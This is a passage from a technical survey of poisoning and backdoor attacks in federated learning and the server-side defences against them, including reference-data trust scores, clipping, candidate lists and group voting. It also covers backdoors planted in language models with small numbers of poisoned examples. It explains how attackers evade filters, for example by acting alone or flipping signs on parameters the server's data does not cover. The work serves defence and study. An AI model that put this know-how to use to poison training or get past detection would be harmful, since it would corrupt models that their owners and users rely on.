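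Over 1,000 rounds, the attacker takes part about 10 times. A filter with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 10 per cent false-positive rate flags the attacker about 9 times and honest clients about 999 times. A rule that rejects a fixed number of updates per round has the same problem. If MultiKrum rejects one update per round, it rejects 1,000 updates, of which at least 990 are likely to be honest.

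The filter can also let the attack through even if it is usually right. If it has a 90 per cent chance of catching the attacker each time the attacker takes part, independently of other rounds, the chance of at least one miss in 10 appearances is 65 per cent. *Defending the Edge* (2025) warns that such rare errors can let a backdoor build up over the rounds, even when detection is very accurate. However, one miss may not be enough, because honest updates in later rounds may weaken the backdoor.

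Many experiments, including those of Li and colleagues, avoid this difficulty by having every client take part in every round. The detection rates from such experiments therefore come only from rounds that include attackers.

### Records across rounds

A server can judge each client by its record over many rounds instead of by a single update. As with momentum, this makes a small constant shift easier to notice. Suppose some measurement of a malicious client's updates is always shifted up by half a standard deviation. If the server averages the client's values over k appearances, the noise shrinks by a factor of √k, and the shift becomes 0.5√k standard deviations of the average.

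| Appearances | Rounds needed, drawing 10 of 1,000 clients | Shift, in standard deviations of the average | Detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 2 | 200 | 0.7 | 17% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 47% |
| 25 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 80% |

At a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the server still flags about 50 honest clients for one attacker. To flag only one honest client on average and catch the attacker 90 per cent of the time, it would need to see each client about 77 times, which would take about 7,700 rounds. The average phone behind Google's Japanese keyboard model appeared only slightly more than twice. Ten hospitals that take part in every round would each reach 77 appearances in 77 rounds, so records are much more useful in a small federation of organisations.

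Longer records do not distinguish attackers from honest clients with unusual data, because both can build up the same record. An attacker can also behave honestly until it has a good record, or register again to abandon a bad one.

Random sampling also hinders the attacker. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider a server that draws 10 of 100 clients per round. An attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99 per cent chance of placing at least four malicious clients in a round. They also calculate that an attack has only a one in 100,000 chance of lasting five consecutive rounds, because each round includes a tenth of the clients.

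The second calculation holds for one particular client. If 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, at least one of them takes part in about 67 per cent of rounds, and the chance of this happening in five consecutive rounds is about 13 per cent. An attacker who doesn't need consecutive rounds can wait until a malicious client is next selected.

### Looking for a group when there is only one attacker

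Some filters look for attackers that resemble one another, as FoolsGold does. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, apply this idea to the fine-tuning of large language models, where they found that malicious updates were alike and honest ones were scattered. Their server works in three steps:

1. It links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8.
2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to all the others.
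3. It clusters the clients by these numbers, keeps a group containing more than half of them, and gives the outliers no weight.

The tests of FedGraph used 10 clients in each round, up to 4 of them malicious. When the attackers tried to make a model's answers negative in response to a trigger, FedGraph caught 95.5 per cent of them on average and flagged 2.3 per cent of honest clients. FLAME caught at most 31 per cent of attackers under any of the five attacks and flagged at least 40 per cent of honest clients.

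With a single attacker, FedGraph's detection rate fell to about 30 to 40 per cent, and its false-positive rate rose to about 10 per cent. Judging by the method's steps, this is probably because a lone attacker has no other attackers to be linked to. Suppose four attackers are all linked to one another and six honest clients have no links. Each attacker then has three links, which sets it apart. If there is only one attacker, it has no links either, and its three numbers are the same as those of an honest client. The server could still notice a lone attacker if the honest clients were linked to one another, but that would rely on honest updates being close together, which is premise 2.

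The lone attacker also did less damage when Chen, Xu and colleagues used no defence, so the loss of detection matters less than you would think from the percentages, at least for that attack.

Even several attackers may leave no signs of coordination. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) found that malicious clients with a common aim could get untargeted attacks past eight defences without communicating with one another.

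Fung and colleagues combined FoolsGold, to handle groups of attackers, with a rule from the Krum family, to handle lone attackers. Fenaux and colleagues object that this combination is only as good as Krum against a single attacker, and their experiments show that one attacker can be enough to defeat Krum.

### How few attackers are enough

Those experiments, in *Hammer and Anvil*, tested backdoor attacks on a model that 20 clients trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The attackers were fully informed and adapted their updates to stay within each defence's limits. The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients that defeated each defence and the attack success rate with that many, averaged over three runs.

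| Defence | Malicious clients needed, of 20 | Attack success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3 |
| Limit on update length | 1 | 90.5 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.5 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6 |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 99.8 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9 |

Multi-Metrics, the most resistant, compares updates by three kinds of distance and keeps the 30 per cent with the best scores. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks against 13 defences but ran them against only seven: the six in the table and a variant of the grouped median. They expect the six untested defences to fail for similar reasons. The numbers also depend on the task. Defeating FLAME took eight malicious clients on handwritten digits, with a much smaller network.

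They propose adding a second defence to a filter or robust rule. After aggregation, the server fine-tunes the model on clean data, which removes the weak backdoors that small deviations plant. An attacker must then find a deviation small enough to pass the first defence and large enough to survive the second.

They tested six combinations on CIFAR-10. In the three that combined fine-tuning with FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics, the attackers found no such deviation even with eight malicious clients out of 20, the most that Krum's condition allows. The combination with a length limit failed with four malicious clients, and the two with grouped medians still failed with two. The three successful combinations also held when clients' data differed moderately.

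Calling these defences "undefeated" is generous, because Fenaux and colleagues treat any attack success rate below 50 per cent as safe. With eight attackers, the backdoor still worked 14 per cent of the time with FLAME and fine-tuning, 27 per cent with Krum and 36 per cent with Multi-Metrics. The best of these, FLAME with fine-tuning, reached 74.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 80.1 per cent for FLAME alone against the same number of attackers. The server also needed 2,000 clean examples, slightly fewer than an average client held.

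A single attacker among 20 clients is still 5 per cent of the federation, which is a large share. The same share of a million phones would be 50,000 attackers. The result is directly relevant to a group of 20 organisations, but it doesn't show what a single attacker among a million phones could do.

### The dispute over realistic shares

Researchers have disagreed for years about how many malicious clients a defence should expect. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that the usual experiments assume far too many. Some attack papers let the attacker control 25 per cent of clients, or 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1 per cent for attackers who can only falsify data and 0.01 per cent for those who break into devices and write their own updates.

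Their reasons are partly economic. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a network of hacked ones or build its own, and then keep its code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much control could make more money by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share of phones, but would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against a malicious server. They argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make tampering with model updates unlikely at banks and hospitals.

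They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 in each round, and used untargeted attacks. The table gives the accuracy of plain averaging in per cent.

| Dataset | No attack | False data from 0.1% of clients | False updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

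Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. Their conclusion is fair for false data, but the results in the last column are less reassuring. A loss of 10 points on FEMNIST is serious, especially since they call a smaller fall, from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent, significant for a commercial system. Even with 34,000 clients, 0.01 per cent is only three or four of them.

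Their case for simple defences is stronger. With robust rules, attacks by 1 per cent of clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm bounding, which scales any update longer than a fixed length down to that length, protected the model as well as more complicated rules did. It left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 86.6 per cent, while Krum reduced it to 46.9 per cent. If attackers are this rare, a rule that discards most honest updates, such as Krum, does more damage than the attackers would.

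Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) reached a similar view of norm bounding for backdoors in *RoFL*, but found that it does not rule them out. Limiting the length of updates removed much of the advantage of writing false updates directly, so an attacker could do little better than train normally on poisoned data. That training still achieved at least 60 per cent of the direct attack's backdoor accuracy.

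The estimate that attackers control only a tiny share of clients also assumes that the operator can keep out fake clients. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, priced fake clients at one dollar each. In one test against norm bounding, 53 of them, costing $53 in total, reduced accuracy from about 84 per cent to about 40 per cent when added to 1,000 honest clients. Houmansadr worked on both papers, and their results are compatible because only the first assumes that registration is secure.

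Others object that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. The rare-input attacks by Wang and colleagues succeeded with 0.5 to 1 per cent of clients, and *DOPA* (2025) reports a backdoor planted by a single client that takes part only occasionally. The single client that overcame a length limit in *Hammer and Anvil* also supports this objection, although it had a 5 per cent share and unusually complete information.

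In the most recent study of the question, Chen, Zhao and colleagues take a position between the two. They made 1 to 10 of 100 clients malicious, drew 10 clients at random for each round, and gave clients different data, computing power and connections. Attackers could not see honest updates or enlarge their own. The server used plain averaging with no defence, because most real systems do. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed, only three offered robust rules such as Krum or Bulyan.

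Under idealised conditions, several backdoor attacks worked almost every time on many datasets. Under more realistic conditions, results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital records, an attack that targets rare inputs remained effective, while three others were much less effective. On photographs and text, several attacks still worked well. Another attack succeeded on shopping records at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, so an operator would probably have noticed.

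Chen, Zhao and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstate the danger but backdoors remain a real threat. Their "practical" range of 1 to 10 per cent is 10 to 1,000 times higher than the limits in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Since they tested no defences, their results don't show whether a length limit would have stopped the attacks that worked.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. An operator of a large phone app with secure registration has little reason to prepare for 20 per cent of its clients attacking, and a length limit handles much of the threat from untargeted attacks. Tests have not settled whether 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of clients can plant a lasting targeted fault despite such a limit. The tests of untargeted attacks at those shares do not answer this, and the successful backdoor tests mostly use larger shares.

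*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) questions whether the number of malicious clients is the right thing to estimate. Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow instructions, often on text from unchecked sources. In the paper's experiments, poisoned examples were spread among clients with no bad intentions. A backdoor began to appear when 2 per cent of the data was poisoned, and at 10 per cent it worked more than 85 per cent of the time. A filter that looks for a few unusual clients may find none, since every client can hold a small share of the poisoned examples.

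### A number of examples or a share of them

Evidence from centralised training suggests that a backdoor's success may depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

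In these tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the attack. Training on clean data after the poisoning gradually weakened a backdoor.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user called Michael. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists, which contained no German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German for 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and for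 none of the others.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone leave open whether the odd behaviour goes with the task or with the name, and the clean lists rule out the task. The backdoor still needed some minimum number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues did not test whether the same thing happens in federated learning. If it does, honest clients could supply the contrast that makes a backdoor work, and a server that tested a malicious client's contribution by itself might find nothing wrong.

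General damage, by contrast, shrank with the share of corrupt training data in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026). When a share ε of the data was corrupt, language models became worse at predicting clean text by an amount roughly proportional to a power of ε. This fits the dispute over federated learning, where the most reassuring results concern untargeted attacks and the worrying ones concern backdoors.

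The 250-document figure does not translate into a number of clients, because a single client could hold all 250, or far more, and reuse them each time it takes part. But the server may seldom select that client, averages its update with many others, and can limit the update's length. A Byzantine client can also send an update that no data would produce, which an attacker who can only poison documents cannot do.

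A simple calculation shows when a federation would dilute a single attacker. Suppose the server draws n of N clients at random for each of T rounds and gives each of them equal weight. The attacker takes part in about T × n/N rounds and has a weight of 1/n in each, so its total weight is

T × (n/N) × (1/n) = T/N

With 1,000 clients and 1,000 rounds, the attacker's total weight is 1, as if the attacker had supplied the whole update for one round. With 100,000 clients and the same number of rounds, it is 0.01. But if the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of clients, the total stays the same. This case is closer to the language-model experiments, in which larger datasets also meant longer training. In either case, honest updates in later rounds may undo some of the attacker's work, so equal total weight does not guarantee an equally strong backdoor.

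## Defences that do not rely on agreement among updates

Most of the defences described so far compare clients' updates with one another. No such comparison can reliably find the right answer if half of the clients are malicious, as the even split of zeros and ones shows. A server can avoid this limit by using information from outside the updates, or by returning more than one model. It can also restrict how far any client moves the model, or let separately trained models vote on each answer. These last two approaches can protect well against a few attackers, but they are still subject to the limit.

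### Clean data at the server

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small dataset of its own. The server collects perhaps 100 examples that it knows to be correct and trains on them in every round, just as a client would. This produces a reference update g₀. The server then gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score:

TSᵢ = max(0, cosine similarity of gᵢ and g₀)

It rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes an average, with the trust scores as weights:

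result = [ Σᵢ TSᵢ × (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) × gᵢ ] ÷ Σᵢ TSᵢ

An update that points away from the reference gets a score of zero and has no effect on the aggregate. Rescaling prevents an attacker from gaining influence by sending a very large update.

With fewer than 100 clean examples and 40 to 60 per cent of clients malicious, the final models were as accurate as those from plain averaging without an attack. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 4 per cent both for plain averaging without an attack and for this rule with 60 per cent of clients malicious, even though the attackers had designed their updates to defeat it.

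Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the final error that holds for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes that the clean data and all the clients' data come from the same distribution, and that the loss function has a single best setting of the parameters. The limit grows roughly in proportion to √(d/m₀), where d is the number of parameters and m₀ the number of clean examples. With a million parameters and 100 clean examples, this factor is 100, so the limit is of little use for large neural networks.

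Collecting clean data can be cheap. According to *FLTrust*, Google has had employees type on its keyboard for this purpose. Liu and colleagues, who developed LiD-FL, object that privacy-sensitive projects may have no such data and that a representative set is hard to gather. Their objection is much stronger for hospital records than for handwritten digits.

The direction of an update is only an indirect sign of its quality. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, the server instead measures the loss of each client's model on the clean data. It divides these losses into two groups with k-means and averages the models in the low-loss group. The reason this can work without an honest majority is easiest to see if the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss:

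1. The lowest loss among all the clients' models is no higher than the lowest among the honest ones.
2. The lowest honest loss is no higher than the average honest loss.
3. Suppose the loss on the clean data never differs from the true loss by more than δ. The selected model's true loss is then at most 2δ above the honest clients' average.

The number of attackers does not appear in this bound, and one honest client is enough. The experiments ran for 50 rounds with ten clients, five of which were malicious from round 15 onwards. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the attackers flipped labels.

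| Dataset | Loss-based clustering, no attack | Loss-based clustering | Coordinate-wise median | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 67.0 | 64.9 | 33.2 | 65.1 |
| Clothing pictures | 88.9 | 88.7 | 35.8 | 43.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.5 | 98.4 | 41.3 | 49.8 |

These conditions were favourable. For CIFAR-10, the server had about 5,000 clean photographs, as many as each client had, and all the clients had similar data. If the clients' data differed more, k-means could exclude honest clients whose models do badly on the server's examples.

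*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has each client train on a few examples from the server as well as on its own data. A model is usually very confident about examples it has trained on, and poisoning tends to reduce that confidence. Before the clients start, the server simulates honest clients and clients that use known attacks, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier uses two measures of how much a model's confidence on the server's examples differs from that of an honest reference model.

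Tests of the method used 30 clients, up to 90 per cent of them malicious, and seven kinds of attack at once. With 90 per cent of clients malicious and data that differed greatly between clients, the method reached 92.9 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, while FLTrust reached 27.4 per cent. Plain averaging without attackers reached 97.3 per cent. In a smaller test with seven attackers and one honest client, the server accepted no malicious updates in ten rounds.

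The comparison with FLTrust is unfair, however, because FLTrust was designed for a clean set of about 100 examples and was given only 0.01 per cent of each dataset, or six or seven images of digits. The attacks also seem weak given the number of attackers. When clients had similar data, the coordinate-wise median reached 75.7 per cent accuracy with 90 per cent of clients malicious, although a coordinated majority could have set the median to any value. The attackers used seven different methods and probably hindered one another.

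The seven attacks included a backdoor, but Jiang and colleagues report no attack success rate. Their classifier is trained on known attacks, so it may miss a new one if the client's model still makes confident predictions on the server's examples.

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) uses the server's data both to filter updates and to train the model. The server estimates how much each update would reduce its own loss, subtracts a penalty for length, and rejects the half with the lowest scores. It takes the geometric median of the rest, limits the length of the result, and then trains the model a little further on its own data.

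The server had 900 images for each task. For handwritten characters, these were computer-generated letters and digits in a cursive font. For CIFAR-10, they were photographs from another collection. Training on these images alone gave at most about 22 per cent accuracy, but the images were far more useful when combined with the clients' updates. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, 20 in each round. Half of the attackers reversed the signs of their updates and the other half falsified labels.

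| Method | No attackers | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median with a length limit | 73.8 | 66.1 | 9.0 |
| The same, with the filter | 71.7 | 56.6 | 9.9 |
| The same, with server training | 74.1 | 66.3 | 9.3 |
| The same, with both | 71.6 | 70.3 | 53.6 |

When 30 per cent of clients were malicious, the filter alone did more harm than good. Mai and colleagues explain that the geometric median can already cope with a minority of attackers, and that the filter also removes honest updates. When 60 per cent were malicious, the model learned almost nothing unless the server used both methods. The combination did better on handwritten characters, where its best setting reached 79.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.8 per cent for the geometric median without attackers.

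### Inputs missing from the clean data

The server's 900 photographs included no frogs, although frogs are one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The experiments did not test an attack on that class alone.

Suppose a server uses FLTrust to train a model with two parameters, and the second parameter affects only the model's answers about frogs. The server's data contains no frogs, so its reference update is (1, 0). An honest client sends (0.8, 0.6), and a malicious client sends (0.8, −0.6), which changes the second parameter by the same amount in the opposite direction. Both updates get a trust score of 0.8, so their average is (0.8, 0), and the malicious update cancels everything the honest client contributed about frogs.

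The same happens wherever the reference update is zero, because reversing the sign of a client's value there changes neither the trust score nor the length of the client's update. Tests of loss or confidence on clean examples fail for a similar reason, since they cannot distinguish two models that give identical outputs on all of those examples. In a real network most parameters affect several classes, so an attack on one class may leave some trace in the others, but the server cannot count on this.

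Server training could even make the problem worse. Training on a picture of anything other than a frog lowers the model's output for frogs. A server that trains only on the other nine classes therefore makes the model less likely to predict frogs, even without an attacker.

Adding frogs to the clean data would solve this problem but not the problem of backdoors, because the server does not know the trigger and is unlikely to have examples of it. In the loss bound above, δ covers this failure. If an attack raises the loss by 4 on 0.5 per cent of inputs, the true average loss rises by 0.02, but the server measures no change if none of those inputs are in the clean data.

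Clean data on the server help against a lone attacker because the server can test each client without looking for similar clients. Small shifts are harder to detect because an attacker can hide them in the noise of the server's reference update. If the server has 100 examples and each honest client has 600, that noise is about √6, or 2.4, times as large as in an honest client's update.

### Limits on every client's influence

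A server that cannot identify attackers can restrict all clients equally by clipping, or norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a chosen limit τ. Two clipped updates are at most 2τ apart, so replacing f honest updates with malicious ones moves the plain average of n clipped updates by at most 2fτ/n. With 100 clients and a limit of 1, this bound is 0.02 for one attacker, 0.2 for ten and 1.2 for sixty. The protection weakens gradually instead of failing suddenly when half the clients are malicious, but a malicious majority can still move the model the wrong way. If 40 honest clients send 1 and 60 malicious clients send −1, the average is −0.2.

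In experiments by Liu and colleagues with 60 per cent of clients malicious, averaging with a limit on the length of each update withstood random noise. Under five other attacks, a neural network trained to recognise handwritten characters reached at most 6 per cent accuracy.

A few attackers can also do narrow damage within the limit. In the earlier spam filter, lowering the weight of one rare word by 1 was enough to let a spam message through. With a limit of 1, one attacker among 100 clients can lower that weight by 0.01 per round. The attacker therefore needs 100 rounds to let the message through, if it is present in every round and no honest client has data that would push the weight back up.

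Clipping can leave accuracy almost unchanged, as it did in the large CIFAR-10 simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues, but its effect depends on the limit set on update length. A high limit barely restrains attackers, and lowering it slows training because honest updates are shortened as well. Clipping may affect clients with unusual data most, because their updates are often long.

Random noise can blur the effect that remains. Suppose an attack moves the finished model by a distance D, and the server adds independent noise with standard deviation s to every parameter. The probability that the noisy model gives any particular answer then changes by at most

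2Φ(D/(2s)) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If D is 0.02 and s is 0.01, the attack could still change the probability by 68 percentage points. Raising s to 0.1 reduces this to 8 points. But across a million parameters, noise of that size typically moves the model a distance of 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100, which is 5,000 times as far as the attack did. This explains why noise alone ruined accuracy in the FLAME experiment, and why FLAME filters and clips updates first.

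CRFL, an earlier defence, combines clipping and noise to give a formal guarantee against one kind of backdoor, provided that the attackers change only a limited amount of their data. In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that a malicious client can change as much of its data as it likes. Without that limit, they put CRFL's guaranteed accuracy at zero with a single malicious client, although the model's actual accuracy may be higher.

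### Several candidate models

In list-decodable learning, the server keeps a list of models and guarantees only that at least one of them is good. In the even split, no single answer is safe, but a server that returns both 0 and 1 is certain to include the right one.

In LiD-FL, the server needs to know a minimum honest share γ, which can be below one half. It keeps q models and repeats these steps:

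1. It picks one model from the list and one client, both at random.
2. The client trains the model and returns an update, and the server adds the resulting model to the list.
3. Every client votes for one of the q + 1 models. Honest clients choose the one with the lowest loss on their own data.
4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

The list must contain at least 1/γ models, rounded down. Suppose 14 of 35 clients are honest, so γ is 0.4. The server then needs two models, and each vote has three candidates. The candidate with the fewest votes is dropped, and it can have at most 11 of the 35 votes, so a model that all 14 honest clients vote for stays on the list.

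The honest clients need not outnumber the attackers, but they must agree on the best model. The convergence proof assumes that their data come from the same distribution and that each can estimate the losses accurately. With two models and 40 per cent of clients honest, the proof requires each estimate to be accurate with probability above about 94 per cent.

Progress is also slow. A round is sure to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens with probability at least γ/q. This bound is 20 per cent in the example, and 4 per cent if only a fifth of the clients are honest and the list has five models.

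Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL with 35 clients, 60 per cent of them malicious. A neural network trained on handwritten characters reached 71 to 73 per cent accuracy under all six attacks when the attackers voted for the worst model. When they voted at random for any model except the best, accuracy under one attack fell to 60 per cent. The other methods never exceeded 33 per cent, except against random noise, where averaging with a length limit did better than LiD-FL.

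These figures are for the best model on the final list, but LiD-FL leaves the choice of model to the clients, each of which can test the models on its own data. Honest clients can easily reject a model that gives wrong answers everywhere, but a client with no examples of the attacked inputs has no reason to prefer a clean model to one with a backdoor. The voting during training has the same weakness, so honest clients may vote to keep a backdoored model.

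LiD-FL may be particularly unsuitable against a few attackers with narrow aims. If most clients are honest, a list of one model is enough, so there is no other model to choose. The server also applies the selected client's whole update instead of averaging it with others, so an attacker's update is undiluted even if the server selects that attacker only once. The tests of LiD-FL did not include backdoors.

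*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups similar updates with a density-based algorithm, averages each group separately, and returns each average only to that group's members, so nobody has to decide which group is honest. If the algorithm correctly separates attackers from honest clients, the attackers train a bad model for themselves while the honest clients continue with a good one, even if the honest clients are a minority.

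The resulting models were on average about 0.8 percentage points less accurate than one trained without attacks, and targeted attacks succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time. But the method depends entirely on premise 3, that harmful updates lie outside the honest ones. An attacker that stays close to honest updates will join the honest group and affect its model. Wang and colleagues regard it as a bonus if a malicious client behaves honestly enough to join that group, but this is true only if its behaviour is really honest. An honest client with unusual data may end up in a group of its own and gain nothing from the others.

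### Voting by separately trained models

FLCert divides the clients into separate groups, and each group trains its own model independently. It classifies an input by having every model vote for a label and choosing the label with the most votes. Each client belongs to only one group, so f attackers can corrupt at most f models.

Suppose there are 21 groups, and without an attack 15 models label a picture "car" and 6 label it "bird". In the worst case, each attacker controls a different model that would have voted for "car" and makes it vote for "bird":

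| Attackers | Votes for "car" | Votes for "bird" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 6 | Car |
| 1 | 14 | 7 | Car |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | Car |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | Bird |

Every attacker reduces the gap by two votes, so the answer is safe if the gap is more than 2f. Here the gap is 9, which is enough for four attackers but not for five. (If a fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the original label, a gap of exactly 2f is also enough.)

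The guarantee holds whatever the attackers send, because the calculation assumes that they fully control the models in their groups. Making their updates look honest therefore does not help them. The server does not try to detect attackers, so it does not exclude honest clients by mistake.

This approach handles narrow attacks better than a limit on the distance between updates, because it guarantees the answer to a particular input. A model from a group with no attackers has not been exposed to the backdoor. If 15 such models classify a picture with a trigger as a car, four attackers in other groups cannot change the result. Cao and colleagues found that the guarantees for pictures with triggers were about as good as those for ordinary pictures, because a small trigger hardly affects a clean model.

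The guarantee covers a fixed number of attackers, whatever their share of the clients. With 21 groups, the 15–6 vote is safe against four attackers, whether they are 19 per cent of 21 clients or 0.02 per cent of 21,000. Even a unanimous vote would tolerate only ten. Voting is therefore strongest when attackers are very few, and an attacker who can register many fake clients can quickly exceed the limit.

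Rare inputs remain a problem. If only 8 clients have examples of a class, at most 8 of the 21 models can learn it, and the other 13 may agree on a wrong label even without an attack. Having so few honest clients with relevant examples narrows the vote gap, just as it weakens a local majority.

The usual measure of these methods is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the answer is guaranteed to be correct despite a given number of attackers. Cao and colleagues divided 1,000 clients into 500 groups. With 100 malicious clients, certified accuracy on handwritten digits was 81 per cent when the clients had similar data and 74 per cent when their data differed. Plain averaging with one model has a certified accuracy of zero if even one client is malicious.

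More groups can withstand more attackers, but each model learns from less data. With 500 groups of about two clients each, the vote is less accurate than a single model when nobody attacks. The server must also store 500 models and run them all for each prediction. Training does not have to take more computation, because each client works on only one model and small groups need fewer rounds. When each client did the same amount of work as in ordinary training, certified accuracy in the test with different data was 73 per cent, almost the maximum.

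A defence with a guarantee may not perform better against a particular attack than one without. When Cao and colleagues ran actual attacks, a single model generally did as well as FLCert or better when few clients were malicious, but FLCert's voting did better when there were more.

### Mixed groups in CARVY-FL

FLCert assigns clients to groups by a fixed calculation from their user IDs, which works much like a random draw. If clients have very different data, some groups may have no examples of a class. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, try to give every group a mixture of data:

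1. Each client trains the same initial model for one pass over its data and sends the changes to the server.
2. The server reduces each set of changes to 20 numbers and clusters them, which shows which clients probably have similar data.
3. It forms each voting group by taking one client from every cluster.
4. The groups train separate models with a method that corrects for differences between clients, and the models vote as before.

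Clustering here has the opposite purpose from its use in a filter, because clients with similar data go into different groups.

The main tests split 100 clients evenly among five kinds of data, each covering two of the ten classes. If the server formed 20 groups of five at random, about 32 per cent of the groups would have no client with a given class, so six or seven of the 20 models could not recognise it. In CARVY-FL's ideal grouping, all 20 models can learn every class, so the vote gaps are wider.

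With 50 handwritten digits per client and no attackers, accuracy was 90.2 per cent for CARVY-FL and 89.7 per cent for FLCert. The methods differed much more in how many attackers they could withstand:

| Certified accuracy above | Most attackers, CARVY-FL | Most attackers, FLCert |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 2 |
| 60% | 9 | 3 |
| 40% | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 9 | 5 |

Withstanding nine attackers requires at least 19 of the 20 models to predict the same class, and they did so on more than 60 per cent of the test images. A comparison method that grouped clients with the same kind of data reached only 26.7 per cent accuracy even without attackers, because each model could recognise just two classes.

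Nakada and colleagues also ran backdoor attacks. With one to three malicious clients, a single shared model gave the attackers' answer almost every time. With eight, the attack success rate on digits was about 50 per cent lower for CARVY-FL than for FLCert. With ten or eleven, CARVY-FL was sometimes worse than FLCert. The attackers occupied as many different groups as possible, so ten of them reached half of CARVY-FL's groups. FLCert's assignment placed some of them together, so they reached 8.7 groups on average.

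The new grouping weakens the guarantee in one respect, because the server in CARVY-FL forms the groups from updates that clients send. A false update might change the clusters and move honest clients too, whereas an attacker in FLCert cannot affect the membership of other groups. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could influence their own placement. Their certified accuracy allows for attackers in any of the groups, but it assumes that the server formed the groups when every client was honest, so it is not a complete proof against clients that attack from the first step.

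### What takes the place of the majority

| Defence | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Clean data at the server | The server's examples are correct and include the kinds of input that attackers target |
| Clipping and noise | Attackers are few enough for their combined influence to stay small |
| LiD-FL | The server knows a minimum honest share, and honest clients can recognise a good model |
| MUDGUARD | Harmful updates form separate groups from honest ones |
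| FLCert and CARVY-FL | Enough models come from groups without attackers and agree on the answer |

LiD-FL with a single model still needs an honest majority of clients. Voting works only if enough clean models agree to outweigh the corrupted ones, and whether they do can vary from input to input.
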